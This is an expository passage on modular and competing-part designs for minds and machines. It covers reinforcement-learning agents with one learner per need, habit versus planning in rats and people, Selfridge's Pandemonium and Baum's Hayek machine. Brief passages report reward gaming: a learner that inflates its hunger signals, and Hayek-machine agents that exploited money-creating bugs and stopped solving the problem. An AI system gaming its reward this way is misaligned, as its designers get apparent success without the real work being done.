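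Now suppose one advocate earns a fee only if A wins, and another only if B wins. Each succeeds when their own search finds something and the rival's does not, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A fee just over 50 makes searching worthwhile, since 0.24 × 50 = 12, the cost of one search. Both advocates then search properly, and the expected total in fees is just over 24 units, barely more than the cost of the two searches.

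When evidence is harder to find, one investigator can do both jobs but costs more. If each search succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the fee must be at least 150 and the expected cost is 72, while two advocates would still cost about 24.

The advantage shrinks if the decision-maker can reward evidence directly. In the first example, a fee just over 20 for each piece of evidence would persuade one neutral investigator to search on both sides, again for about 24 units. But *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans can be cheaper than impartial agents even when contracts reward information. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, so the decision-maker may change nothing because one advocate hid a finding and the other found nothing.

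*A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) shows that opposed interest groups may also gather less information when they investigate the same question. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a group that wants "yes" has a 60 per cent chance of learning the answer. It will report a "yes" and conceal a "no". If no one else is searching, its silence lowers the decision-maker's estimate of "yes" from 50 to 29 per cent. If an opposing group has the same chance of learning the answer and neither reports anything, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. Silence then harms each group less, so each has less reason to search. A designer who wanted more evidence would give the two parts separate questions, as in the example with policies A and B.

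### Whether parts of a brain need incentives

Unlike lawyers, who work for fees, brain regions have no use for payment. Natural selection shapes both the planner and the doer, so it could presumably wire the doer to send accurate signals. The scavenger's two detectors, for instance, respond to a smell without needing a reward.

This objection works against models whose parts have fixed wiring, but it is weaker when the parts learn from their own reward signals. Suppose a feeding system strengthens whatever signals bring it more food, and the planner allows more food when the signal is stronger. The feeding system will learn to send strong signals even when the animal is barely hungry. The planner then has the same problem as a head teacher whose staff inflate grades, even if the feeding system cannot plan a deception. A cap, or a rule that immediately penalizes consumption, would limit the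 damage.

Training every part on the success of the whole animal would remove the reward for exaggeration. But the animal's success or failure may become clear only long after the parts have sent hundreds of signals, so it is hard to learn which signal caused it. A reward tied to one part's job is easier to learn from, but it gives that part an aim of its own.

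## Simulated animals with one learner per need

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg, Dubey, Berwian and Cohen tested whether separate rewards help an animal as a whole to learn. They used simulated animals trained by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour followed by reward more likely. Some animals consisted of several subagents, each serving a separate bodily need. Others learned from a single measure of how well they met all their needs. The animals made of subagents explored without an added rule for exploring, coped better with changing environments and continued to do well as the number of needs increased.

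### A world with four needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic version of the task. An animal lives on a small grid with a different resource in each corner. It has four internal levels, one for each resource, which start at 0.5 and have a set point of 5. On every step the animal moves one square north, south, east or west. Each level rises by the amount of its resource on the new square and falls by 0.004, so a level at its set point would take 1,250 steps to reach zero if the animal gained none of that resource.

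The resources never run out, but an animal that stays beside one lets the other three levels fall. Too much of a resource is as bad as too little. The animal senses only the nearest squares and its own internal levels. It has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it must learn while its levels are falling.

The reward on each step is the reduction in the animal's drive. For a single need, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If the set point for water is 5 and the level rises from 3 to 4, the distance falls from 2 to 1 and the drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. For all four needs together, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances. The two formulas agree when only one level is away from its set point.

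### One network or four

The standard agent uses one neural network to estimate a Q-value for each of the four moves. A Q-value is the total reward that would follow from making a move now and the best moves afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. In these simulations, each step of delay halved a reward's weight (a discount factor of 0.5). After every step, Q-learning shifts the estimate for the last move towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next move.

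The modular agent has four smaller networks, one per need. Each receives the same information as the single network but only the reward for its own need. The agent adds the four networks' Q-values for each possible move and makes the move with the highest total. The networks' aims conflict, because the food network would gain no reward from water however much information it had about it.

Adding the learners' values for each direction allows compromises. Suppose the food learner gives 3 to north and 2 to east, the water learner gives 3 to south and 2 to east, and all their other values are zero. East has the highest total, 4, so the animal goes east, although neither learner ranks it first.

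### Results in stable and changing worlds

Reinforcement learners usually need some random moves, or they may settle on the first tolerable habit they find. Dulberg and colleagues started both designs with entirely random moves, then reduced the random share to 1 per cent over periods ranging from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer periods, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with a period of only one step.

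The modular agent also brought its levels to their set points sooner, while the single network overshot at first. Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, a value neither design had encountered before. Over 50 runs of each design, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover.

The 2023 paper extends the comparison to various environments and to more needs, and the modular agents kept their advantage. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of research on such simulated animals, cites the results as evidence that the modular design is more efficient in complex environments.

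### Why separate learners might learn faster

A learner that serves one need has less to learn. If each internal level could take ten values, a single learner serving four needs might have to deal with 10,000 combinations of levels, while four separate learners would deal with ten values each. With eight needs, the single learner might face 100 million combinations, while the separate learners would face 80 values in total. The saving was less direct in the 2022 simulations, because every module received all four levels and had to learn which three to ignore.

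Some of this benefit may come from dividing up the work rather than from conflict. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that agents with specialised modules, which had no rival needs, learned a navigation task better than agents with less specialised modules and coped better with new versions of it.

Competition between needs may also produce exploration. When the food learner's values dominate, the animal goes to the food, and the water learner gains experience of places its own values would never have led the animal to. Dulberg and colleagues hypothesized this in 2022, and further analysis in the 2023 paper supported it.

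However, learners that share a pool of experience can do worse because each generated little of it. Jang and Kim (2025) discuss this earlier finding, called the "curse of diversity", in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*. Their system combines five learners that share a goal but use different methods. It gives more weight to learners with smaller recent errors and trains each learner mostly on experience that suits it. On 26 video games in which the objective or the amount of randomness changed every 200,000 steps, its win rate was 50.5 per cent, against 16.3 per cent for an earlier system whose learners shared their experience. Sharing is not always harmful, since the four learners in the 2022 simulations learned from the same moves and did well.

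Separate learners may also have less to relearn after a change. If water moves to another corner, the food learner's values are still correct. A single network must revise its estimates because they combine the value of food and water.

### Whether the single network had a fair chance

The 2022 comparison favoured the single network in some respects. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that suited it best and used the same one for the modular agent. They also gave each design about 1.09 million adjustable numbers. But they tested only that size and used a basic single learner, so a larger or more advanced one might have narrowed the gap.

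The two designs also had different rewards. The modules' rewards add up to the reduction in the sum of squared distances, while the single network's reward depends on the square root of the sum of fourth powers of the distances. Suppose one level is 4 units from its set point and another is 1 unit away. Closing the smaller gap gives the modules a total reward of 1 but gives the single network only 0.03. Dulberg and colleagues scored both designs by the sum of the plain distances, which counts every unit of distance equally.

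The difference matters especially in the test with a fixed level. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point, and 15 to the fourth power is 50,625. If the water level then moves from 2 units off target to 1, the single network's drive falls from √50,641 to √50,626, a reward of about 0.03. Before the level was fixed, with the other levels on target, the same improvement would have produced a reward of 3. The single network's reward for looking after the remaining needs has shrunk by a factor of about 90, while the water module still receives 3.

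The single network may therefore have failed because of its reward formula, not because it is a single network. A fairer test would reward it for reducing the sum of squares, but the 2022 paper includes no such test. This problem does not undermine the theoretical reasons to expect separate learners to adapt quickly, but it makes the fixed-level test weak evidence for them.

### When the sum picks the wrong move

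Twenty years before the multiple-selves paper, *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) identified a flaw in adding Q-values. In its design, too, each subagent has its own reward, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value. If each subagent uses Q-learning, the whole agent can behave suboptimally. Each Q-value assumes that later actions will be the best ones for that subagent, but the subagents share one body, and the same actions can't always be best for all of them.

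In the following example, which is not from their paper, the animal starts at a junction. The left path leads to a fork, where the animal can reach either food worth 10 or water worth 9, but not both. The right path leads to a clearing, where it can have both food worth 6 and water worth 6. The trip then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Most the animal can collect | 10 | 12 |
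| Food value plus water value, with Q-learning | 10 + 9 = 19 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Food value plus water value, learned from the animal's actual choices | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

With Q-learning, the food learner calculates its value for "left" as if the animal will then turn towards the food, and the water learner as if it will turn towards the water. The total of 19 includes both rewards, although the animal can get only one, so the animal goes left and collects 10 instead of 12. More experience would not help, because each learner's estimate would already be correct if that learner alone controlled the animal.

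*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows that the problem applies to the method used in the 2023 paper. In the 2025 paper's two-step example, the true values of going left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but the combined Q-values are both 5, so the agent chooses the worse route half the time.

The animal may never reach any reward. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can pursue either of two goals or stay where it is. Suppose food is worth 10, water is worth 9 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going for the food then has a total value of 10, and going for the water has 9. Staying has 0.9 × (10 + 9) = 17.1, because each learner's value assumes that its own goal comes next. The agent makes the same calculation on the next step and stays again. Breaking ties at random, which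 would free Buridan's ass, does not help here because staying has the highest total.

Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a game where a character collects fruit in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. They gave each possible fruit location its own learner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit hardly affected its choices. But the low factor made the signals from distant fruit too weak to distinguish from random noise in the rewards.

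The 2022 simulations used a discount factor of 0.5, which may have kept the modular agent from getting stuck. In one of Laroche and colleagues' examples, with three equally distant fruits, the agent gets stuck only when the factor is above 0.5. They prove that an agent with four reversible moves and no negative rewards never gets stuck if the factor is one third or less. This proof does not cover the simulated animals, which could receive negative rewards. Their world was also forgiving, since an animal that went for food could still go for water later.

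### Learning from what the whole does

Russell and Zimdars avoid the problem with a method called Sarsa, which updates each value using the action that the whole agent actually takes next. At the fork, the animal turns towards the food, because 10 is more than 9. The water learner receives nothing, so its value for "left" falls to 0. The total for "left" is then 10, and the animal correctly goes right. Russell and Zimdars found that with Sarsa the whole agent reaches the best policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation.

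Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that receive full information. A learner that receives only part of the information may be unable to predict what the whole will do next, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the fruit game, each learner received information about only the character's position and one fruit, but learning from the choices of the whole still produced almost perfect play. This method also withstood noise much better than Q-learning with a low discount factor.

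This correction makes the agent slower to adapt when its priorities change. Suppose the animal at the junction becomes so thirsty that water counts three times as much. Going left for the water is now worth 27, and going right is worth 6 + 18 = 24. The Sarsa learners still give "left" a total of 10, because the water learner has only received rewards of zero there. The animal keeps going right until an exploratory move takes it left again. The Q-learners give "left" a total of 10 + 27 = 37, so the animal switches to the better path at once. Their assumption, which misled them earlier, helps here because the water learner has kept an accurate record of how to reach water.

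Mahajan and Seymour found the same weakness in simulations with two kinds of juice. While the agent pursued one juice, Sarsa corrupted the agent's value for the other. Their alternative, soft Q-learning, assumes that later choices will favour better actions without always picking the best one, and it penalises departures from a default pattern of behaviour. In a grid of four rooms where the most valuable goal changed every 1,000 episodes, soft Q-learning collected more reward than the other methods they tested. Ordinary Q-learners needed a carefully chosen schedule of random exploration to perform at their best, which counts against the idea that competition between needs provides all the exploration an agent needs.

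Mahajan and Seymour prove that soft Q-learning combines values correctly when the overall reward is a soft maximum of the separate rewards, which is close to the largest of them. An animal that needs both food and water is closer to maximising a sum, and they report good results for sums as well.

### Giving control to the learner with most to lose

Learners can also compete for control of each action instead of adding their values. In some designs, they pay one another for control. In the robot Humphrys describes in *W-learning* (1995), each learner proposes an action with a weight, W, and the robot carries out the proposal with the highest weight. When a learner's proposal isn't chosen, its weight moves towards the difference between the reward it predicted for that proposal and what it actually got, including the value of the new situation. A learner that gives up little reward when others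 are in control will therefore have a low weight.

Humphrys gives the example of a robot with a food learner and a hiding learner. The hiding learner always proposes going to the nest, with a weight of 9. When the robot has no food, the food learner's weight is 10, so the robot looks for food. Once it is carrying food, the food learner's weight drops to 5 and the robot returns to its nest. Together, the two learners make the robot gather food and bring it home, although neither learner has that goal.

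Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition for each situation eventually settles on one winner, but the winner can depend on which learner led first. In one of his examples, learner 1 loses three units if learner 2's proposal is followed, learner 2 loses nine if learner 3's is followed, and there are no other losses. If learner 2 starts in control, learner 1's weight rises to 3 and it takes over for good. If learner 3 starts, learner 2's weight rises to 9 and it takes over instead. Learner 1 then loses three units every time, although its own proposal would have caused no losses.

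The method also excludes compromises. In the earlier example with north, south and east, neither learner would propose east, so the robot could never choose it. Russell and Zimdars regard the ability to choose such compromises as an advantage of having subagents report values for every action instead of recommending one.

Humphrys used simulated evolution to choose the learners' rewards. Each robot inherited a set of reward functions, spent a "childhood" learning, and then took a fitness test. The fitter robots reproduced. As with the scavenger, selection on whole robots could produce parts with conflicting aims.

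### Faster learning or a better final policy

According to the argument for unity, separate learners cannot end up with a better policy than the best single learner could. The single network in the 2022 paper also learned to reach a range of set points by the end of training. The modular agent's clearest advantage was that it learned to do this sooner and needed less random exploration.

In an experiment on a grid of 25 squares with five pieces of fruit, Laroche and colleagues separated how well values describe a task from how easy they are to learn. They calculated the correct values under several objectives and trained neural networks to predict them, so no network had to explore. With perfectly accurate values, treating the task as a whole produced much better routes than adding up separate values for each fruit. But when the networks had only 1,000 examples to learn from, the separate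 values gave better results because they were easier to learn.

In a stable world, this reason for conflict disappears as the learners gain experience, and a designer could eventually replace them with one network. If needs and surroundings keep changing, that network may always be out of date, so separate learners could remain useful even in a very capable system.

Conflict can also remain inside an agent that behaves perfectly. After learning from the animal's actual choices, at the junction the food learner still values left at 10 and right at 6, while the water learner values them at 0 and 6. The two learners favour opposite paths, but the animal goes right every time, as a single maximiser would.

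## Habit and planning as rival systems

Habit and planning share a goal, unlike the simulated animal's food and water learners, so they can disagree only about which action best serves it. Drummond and Niv (2024) argue in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that both systems calculate which action would serve the person best, and so reject the picture of a devil on one shoulder and an angel on the other.

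### Stored values and mental simulation

Habit relies on stored values for actions, like the Q-values of the simulated animals. These values change only gradually with experience. Researchers call such learning model-free because it needs no model of the world. Planning is model-based, meaning that the brain simulates the consequences of each action with a mental map of what leads to what, then compares the rewards.

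Suppose a commuter has stored values of 8 for the main road and 3 for the back road, and each trip moves the value halfway to what the trip was worth. One morning the radio reports roadworks that make the main road worth 0. A commuter who plans will take the back road that day, but one who relies on habit alone will take the main road twice more, as its value falls from 8 to 4 and then to 2. The radio report cannot change the stored value directly, because the number does not record why the main road was good.

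Planning is slow, and the number of possible paths multiplies with every step. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences to consider. The habit system looks up a stored value instead, which takes the same small effort however distant the reward is.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

The outcome-devaluation experiment separates the two systems in three stages. Rats first learn to press a lever for food, in a few daily sessions or in many (typically 4 or 15). Experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but doing so no longer delivers anything, so they can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. They can work that out only by combining two things they learned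 separately, that the lever produces the food and that the food is now bad.

When food loses its value, rats with moderate training press a lever for it much less, as expected if they are planning, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. Brain damage can reverse either result. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rats with extensive training press less when the food loses its value. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, even rats with moderate training keep pressing. Each system can apparently control the animal without the other.

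A single rat can also switch between the systems partway through a task. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested on a full stomach, the rats still pressed the lever but pulled the chain much less. A difference in certainty can explain this behaviour without assuming that some part of the rat still wanted the food.

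### Relying on the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. In their model, the brain uses the less uncertain estimate for each action. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds. A coin toss is risky, but someone who knows the coin is fair has no uncertainty about what a bet on it is worth.

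The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact about one place on the map immediately changes the value of every action that leads there. Habit updates those values one step at a time, working backward, so it needs more trials. But the brain can explore only some of the possible paths, so in the model each simulated step adds error to planning, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. Habit remains somewhat uncertain even after endless training, because the world may have changed, which makes old experience less relevant.

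An example with invented numbers shows how these differences could produce the rats' behaviour. We can measure uncertainty as variance, the average squared error of an estimate. Planning has a variance of 0.01 per simulated step. Habit has a variance of 0.3 divided by the number of relevant trials, and only the last 20 trials are recent enough to count. To get food, the rat must press a lever and then put its head into a food tray, so the lever is two steps from the reward and the tray is one.

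| Training and action | Habit's variance | Planning's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trials, lever | 0.06 | 0.02 | Planning |
| 20 or more trials, lever | 0.015 | 0.02 | Habit |
| 20 or more trials, tray | 0.015 | 0.01 | Planning |
| 20 or more trials split between two actions with different foods, lever | 0.03 | 0.02 | Planning |

All four rows match what experimenters have found in rats, although Daw and colleagues find the evidence about the tray less persuasive than the rest. Their simulations, which derive both systems' uncertainty from simulated experience, reproduce the pattern.

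This rule is sensible when data and computation are limited, because an estimate with lower variance is on average closer to the truth. The brain could do better by averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more certain one. In the second row of the table, that would reduce the variance to about 0.009 if the systems' errors were independent. Daw and colleagues allow for such averaging but mostly use the simpler rule.

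Choosing between habit and planning saves no effort if the brain has to finish planning before it can compare their results. It must judge in advance whether more planning is worthwhile. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain could make the comparison at each stage of the search, and use a stored value once further search would take more time or energy than it is worth. Chess players similarly calculate a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position from experience. In such cases habit and planning work together on a single decision.

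### The two-step task

Rats in a devaluation experiment face one abrupt change. In 2011, Daw and other colleagues published a task that can measure people's reliance on habit and planning over many ordinary choices. In a version for children, which Drummond and Niv describe, the player picks one of two spaceships. Spaceship A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet 30 per cent of the time. Spaceship B has the reverse odds. On each planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. The chance that each alien has treasure changes slowly.

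Suppose a player takes spaceship A, lands on the purple planet by the rare route and receives treasure. Habit favours A again, because reward followed that choice. Planning favours B, because B is more likely to reach the purple planet. After a common trip that ends in treasure, both systems favour the same ship. Researchers can therefore tell the systems apart by looking at choices after rare trips.

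The choices in the 2011 study showed signs of both systems, and many researchers took this as evidence that people use habit and planning in parallel. Later experiments seemed consistent with this view. Stress reduced planning, as did a second task that occupied working memory. Young children relied mostly on model-free learning, and planning emerged in adolescence.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare proposed that the apparent habits might be planning based on a mistaken understanding of the task. For example, someone might believe that the choice of spaceship affects how generous the aliens are. After a rare trip that ended in treasure, this person would plan to take the same ship again, which is also the choice that habit predicts. They tested the idea in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), using stories that explained the rare trips. One version, with 21 participants,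 involved magic carpets, and another, with 24, involved spaceships.

*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) reports that people given fuller instructions mostly planned and showed little, if any, simple model-free influence. It also shows that planning with an incorrect model can look like a mixture of habit and planning. A later article by the same researchers, with almost the same title, adds that participants often do form incorrect models.

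This challenge seriously weakens the 2011 result as evidence that two systems compete in people. It also makes the findings on stress and distraction harder to interpret, since a distracted person might plan with a worse map instead of falling back on habit. It does not affect the devaluation experiments in rats or contradict Daw and colleagues' 2005 theory, which predicted that unexpected changes in a task would favour planning. The two-step task requires little looking ahead and its rewards keep changing, so a well-informed player has little reason to rely on habit. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn which strategy to use, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the choice.

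### How many systems a mind should have

Daw and colleagues start with two systems and ask how to choose between them. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, ask how many systems a boundedly optimal mind should have. Ideally, a mind would decide afresh how much thought to give each problem, but this decision, called metareasoning, itself takes a great deal of thought. A mind can simplify it by choosing from a small set of systems that do different amounts of computation. A larger set is more likely to include a system that suits the problem, but choosing from it takes more time and effort.

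In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021), Milli and colleagues simulated this trade-off in two settings: a single choice between two options, and a task that requires planning several uncertain steps ahead. The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how costly metareasoning was. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other was slow but accurate. They report a plausible range of conditions in which the best design combines a system that does not deliberate at all with one that does.

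The example below is much simpler than their simulations. A person faces three equally common kinds of decision, each with two options. The right option is worth 5 units in a small decision, 20 in a medium one and 100 in a large one, and the wrong option is worth nothing. The person could have any of three systems:

- Habit is right 60 per cent of the time and uses no effort.
- Brief thought is right 80 per cent of the time and uses 3 units of effort.
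- Long thought is always right and uses 10 units.

A person with one system never has to choose. Choosing between two systems uses 1 unit per decision, and choosing among three uses 2. The table gives the total score for one decision of each kind, assuming the person always picks the most suitable system available.

| Systems | Small | Medium | Large | Effort of choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
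| Habit | 3 | 12 | 60 | 0 | 75 |
| Brief thought | 1 | 13 | 77 | 0 | 91 |
| Long thought | −5 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 95 |
| Habit and brief thought | 3 | 13 | 77 | 3 | 90 |
| Brief and long thought | 1 | 13 | 90 | 3 | 101 |
| Habit and long thought | 3 | 12 | 90 | 3 | 102 |
| All three | 3 | 13 | 90 | 6 | 100 |

Habit and long thought together score 102, more than any single system or all three together. Adding brief thought would improve medium decisions by 1 unit but add 3 units of effort in choosing between systems. If choosing took almost no effort, all three systems would be best. If each extra system added more than about 3.3 units of effort per decision, long thought alone would be best. The result also depends on decisions varying in value. If every decision were worth 20, brief thought alone would be best, because the person would never need to switch.

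The two systems in the best pair often disagree. Habit is wrong in 40 per cent of medium decisions, and long thought would lead to the other option in all of them. But using long thought on every medium decision would take 10 units of effort and gain only 8 on average (40 per cent of 20), so the best design leaves these disagreements unresolved.

### How much the argument supports

The example and the simulations show that a pair of fast and slow systems can be the best design, but they don't show that the brain has exactly two. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) distinguishes four systems: reflexes, learned triggers for instinctive behaviour, stored chains of action, and deliberation. Drummond and Niv suggest that people may also choose by recalling a few individual past episodes, which would help when they have too little experience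 for either habit or planning.

The best number of systems also depends on how much effort thinking and choosing take. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, acknowledge that cognitive limits are hard to measure, and that researchers who assume convenient ones can make almost any behaviour look rational. There may be other reasons to have two systems. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, argue that combining a simple mechanism with a more complex one helps keep the description of an agent's behaviour short, which makes that behaviour more adaptive.

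In these models, the benefit comes from having different methods, and disagreement is a by-product. A person who picks one system before starting to think may never notice that the other would have given a different answer. The two systems conflict openly only when both produce a recommendation, as in the 2005 model.

Habit and planning can disagree even when they share the same goal. Daw and colleagues contrast their account, in which both systems are "pursuing identical rational ends", with theories in economics in which impulsive or emotional influences interfere with a more rational system. If a rat with a strong habit received the spoiled food each time it pressed the lever, the lever's stored value would fall until habit and planning agreed. Brocas and Carrillo's planner and doer, by contrast, would have different goals even if they had the same information.

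More computation could remove the need for two systems, because Daw and colleagues say the reason for having both is that a complete calculation is intractable. In the example, if all thinking and choosing took a tenth of the effort, long thought alone would score 122, and adding habit would lower the total. But if the decisions also became a tenth as important, perhaps because a faster mind took on many smaller decisions, combining habit with long thought would again be the best design.

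## Programs and robots built on competition

Anyone can read the rules of a machine that an engineer has built from competing parts, whereas researchers have to use behaviour and brain damage to infer how habit and planning compete. Three well-known designs from the first decades of artificial intelligence use competing parts: Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, Eric Baum's Hayek machine and Rodney Brooks's layered robots. Each served one designer's purpose, but they differ in how far the rules also give the parts aims of their own.

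### Pandemonium

In November 1958 Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT, presented a design for a program that learns to recognise patterns, such as printed letters or the dots and dashes of Morse code. The program consists of many small parts, which he called demons, arranged in four layers.

1. Data demons store the image and pass it on.
2. Computational demons each measure one feature of the image, such as the number of vertical strokes.
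3. Cognitive demons each represent one letter. Each multiplies the feature signals by its own set of weights and adds up the results. In Selfridge's metaphor it then shrieks, and a higher total makes a louder shriek.
4. A single decision demon chooses the letter with the loudest shriek.

The weights in this table are made up, for a program with only three letters.

| Letter demon | Weight per vertical stroke | Weight per slanted stroke | Weight per closed loop |
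|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| K | 2 | 3 | −4 |

For a clear R, which has one vertical stroke, one slanted stroke and one loop, P scores 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, R scores 6 and K scores 1, so R wins. For a clear P, which has no slanted stroke, P beats R 6 to 5. For a clear K, which has two slanted strokes and no loop, K beats R 8 to 4.

Now suppose a smudge hides most of the R's slanted leg, and the signal for slanted strokes falls from 1 to 0.2. P then scores 5.4 and R scores 5.2, so the program gives the wrong answer. To improve, it makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that raise its score on a set of examples. Raising R's weight for slanted strokes from 1 to 2.5 increases R's total for the smudged letter to 5.5, just enough to beat P. Raising it to 4 would make R wrongly beat K by 10 to 8 on a clear K.

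The program can also replace its feature demons. Selfridge judged each demon's worth by the size of its weights across all the letters. The program removes demons with little worth and makes new ones by altering a useful demon or combining two. This measure can overrate a demon. In the table, the demon for vertical strokes has sizeable weights, but it never affects which letter wins because it adds the same amount to every letter's total.

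Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) gave two reasons for building a program this way. Handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and an engineer can modify a set of nearly independent modules more easily than a machine whose parts all affect one another at once. Mind Hacks' *Pandemonium's friendly demons* (2021) traces the design's influence through neural network research to modern machine learning. According to Sinauer's textbook demonstration *Pandemonium*, the design's structure turned out to resemble the primate brain's in some important ways.

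Letter demons such as P and R reach conflicting verdicts because they weigh the same signals differently. The program keeps a change of weights only if it then recognises more letters overall, so no letter demon gains anything by winning. If one did, the R demon could double all its weights and beat P by 10 to 6 on a clear P. The demons in Pandemonium therefore compete without having different aims. More computation would allow more feature demons and fewer mistakes, but the program would still have to compare candidates whenever an image was ambiguous.

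### Rules that pay for control

Pandemonium makes one decision and can get immediate feedback on whether it was right. In many tasks, though, a reward arrives only after a long series of actions, and the learner has to work out which of them helped. In the 1980s, John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed that a program's parts could solve this problem by paying one another.

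Holland's classifier systems consist of rules of the form "if this condition holds, post this message". The messages go on a shared board, where they can satisfy the conditions of other rules or cause an action. When a rule's condition is satisfied, it bids for the right to post. Each rule has a strength, and a rule that wins gives up the amount of its bid to the rule whose message satisfied its condition. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

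Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. On the first run, A and B each give up 10 and receive 10, while C gives up 10 and receives 50, so C's strength rises to 140. On the second run, C bids 14, which raises B's strength to 104. On the third run, B bids 10.4, which raises A's strength to 100.4. The reward moves back along the chain by one rule per run, although no rule stores a record of the whole chain.

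In practice, these chains were seldom stable beyond a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame the way classifier systems divide rewards. Many rules are active at once, and those active when a reward arrives usually share it. If one useful rule and nine useless ones share a reward of 50, each receives 5. Even a rule that made the reward less likely would receive an equal share if it were active at the time.

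Bidding also puts an awkward limit on what the rules can express. A rule goes broke unless the rules that follow it bid more, on average, than it does. A human programmer would naturally give the highest bids to the most urgent rules, even when they come first, and those rules would go broke.

### The Hayek machine

Baum, then at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, designed a stricter economy and named it after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices coordinate knowledge that no central authority could collect. He introduced it in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* in 1996. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), he describes the goal as giving each agent a motive to improve the performance of the whole system.

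The agents are small computer programs, each with a sum of money. In the version from 2000, the machine solves a problem through a series of auctions.

1. Every agent simulates what its program would do to the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The first winner pays the world.
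3. The winner carries out its actions. It keeps any reward that follows, and it receives the winning bid in the next auction.

Wealthy agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take about a tenth of their profits. Each agent pays a small tax on the computation it uses. The system removes an agent when its money falls below its starting capital.

Suppose three agents solve a puzzle worth 10 units.

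| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Third | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A newcomer that does the second agent's job equally well can bid 8 and still make a profit of 1. The first agent then receives 8 instead of 7, so competition passes more of the reward back to the agent that made the later steps possible. A newcomer that bids 8 but leaves the puzzle in a worse state might receive only 3 from the next bidder, and after a few such losses it would disappear. Once competition has pushed every bid up to what the position is worth, a new agent can make money only by getting more reward from the world.

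### Why money and ownership mattered

This result depends on two conditions. Money must be conserved, so that whatever one agent pays, another receives. Everything must also have an owner whose rights the others cannot override. Baum and Durdanovic met the second condition by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time. Only the owner can act on the world or collect rewards from it. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

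Conserving money matters because it keeps agents from profiting without doing useful work. Suppose two agents take turns picking up a block and putting it back, each paying the other 5 units. With conserved money neither gains, and the tax slowly bankrupts both. If a bug added 1 unit to every payment, both would grow rich without solving anything. Baum and Durdanovic saw this kind of failure more than once, through bugs and in deliberate tests. Whenever the system could create money, the agents came to exploit that and stopped cooperating on the problem. When a high tax drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

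They also tested a rule that researchers had recommended for classifier systems, in which a higher bid makes an agent more likely to win but does not guarantee it. An owner could then lose the world to a lower bidder. With only this change, the machine never solved a problem with more than six blocks. The rule is especially damaging in long chains of auctions. If the best bidder wins each auction 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the best bidder wins 100 in a row is about 0.003 per cent.

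### Stacking blocks

The blocks came from a standard test called Blocks World. Baum and Durdanovic's version has four stacks of coloured blocks. One is a template, which the program cannot touch. The other three contain between them the same set of colours in random order. The program can move only the top block of a stack, and it has to build a copy of the template in a particular place and then declare that it has finished. The reward, which equals the height of the template, comes only at the end, and the program gets nothing if it declares too early or runs out of moves.

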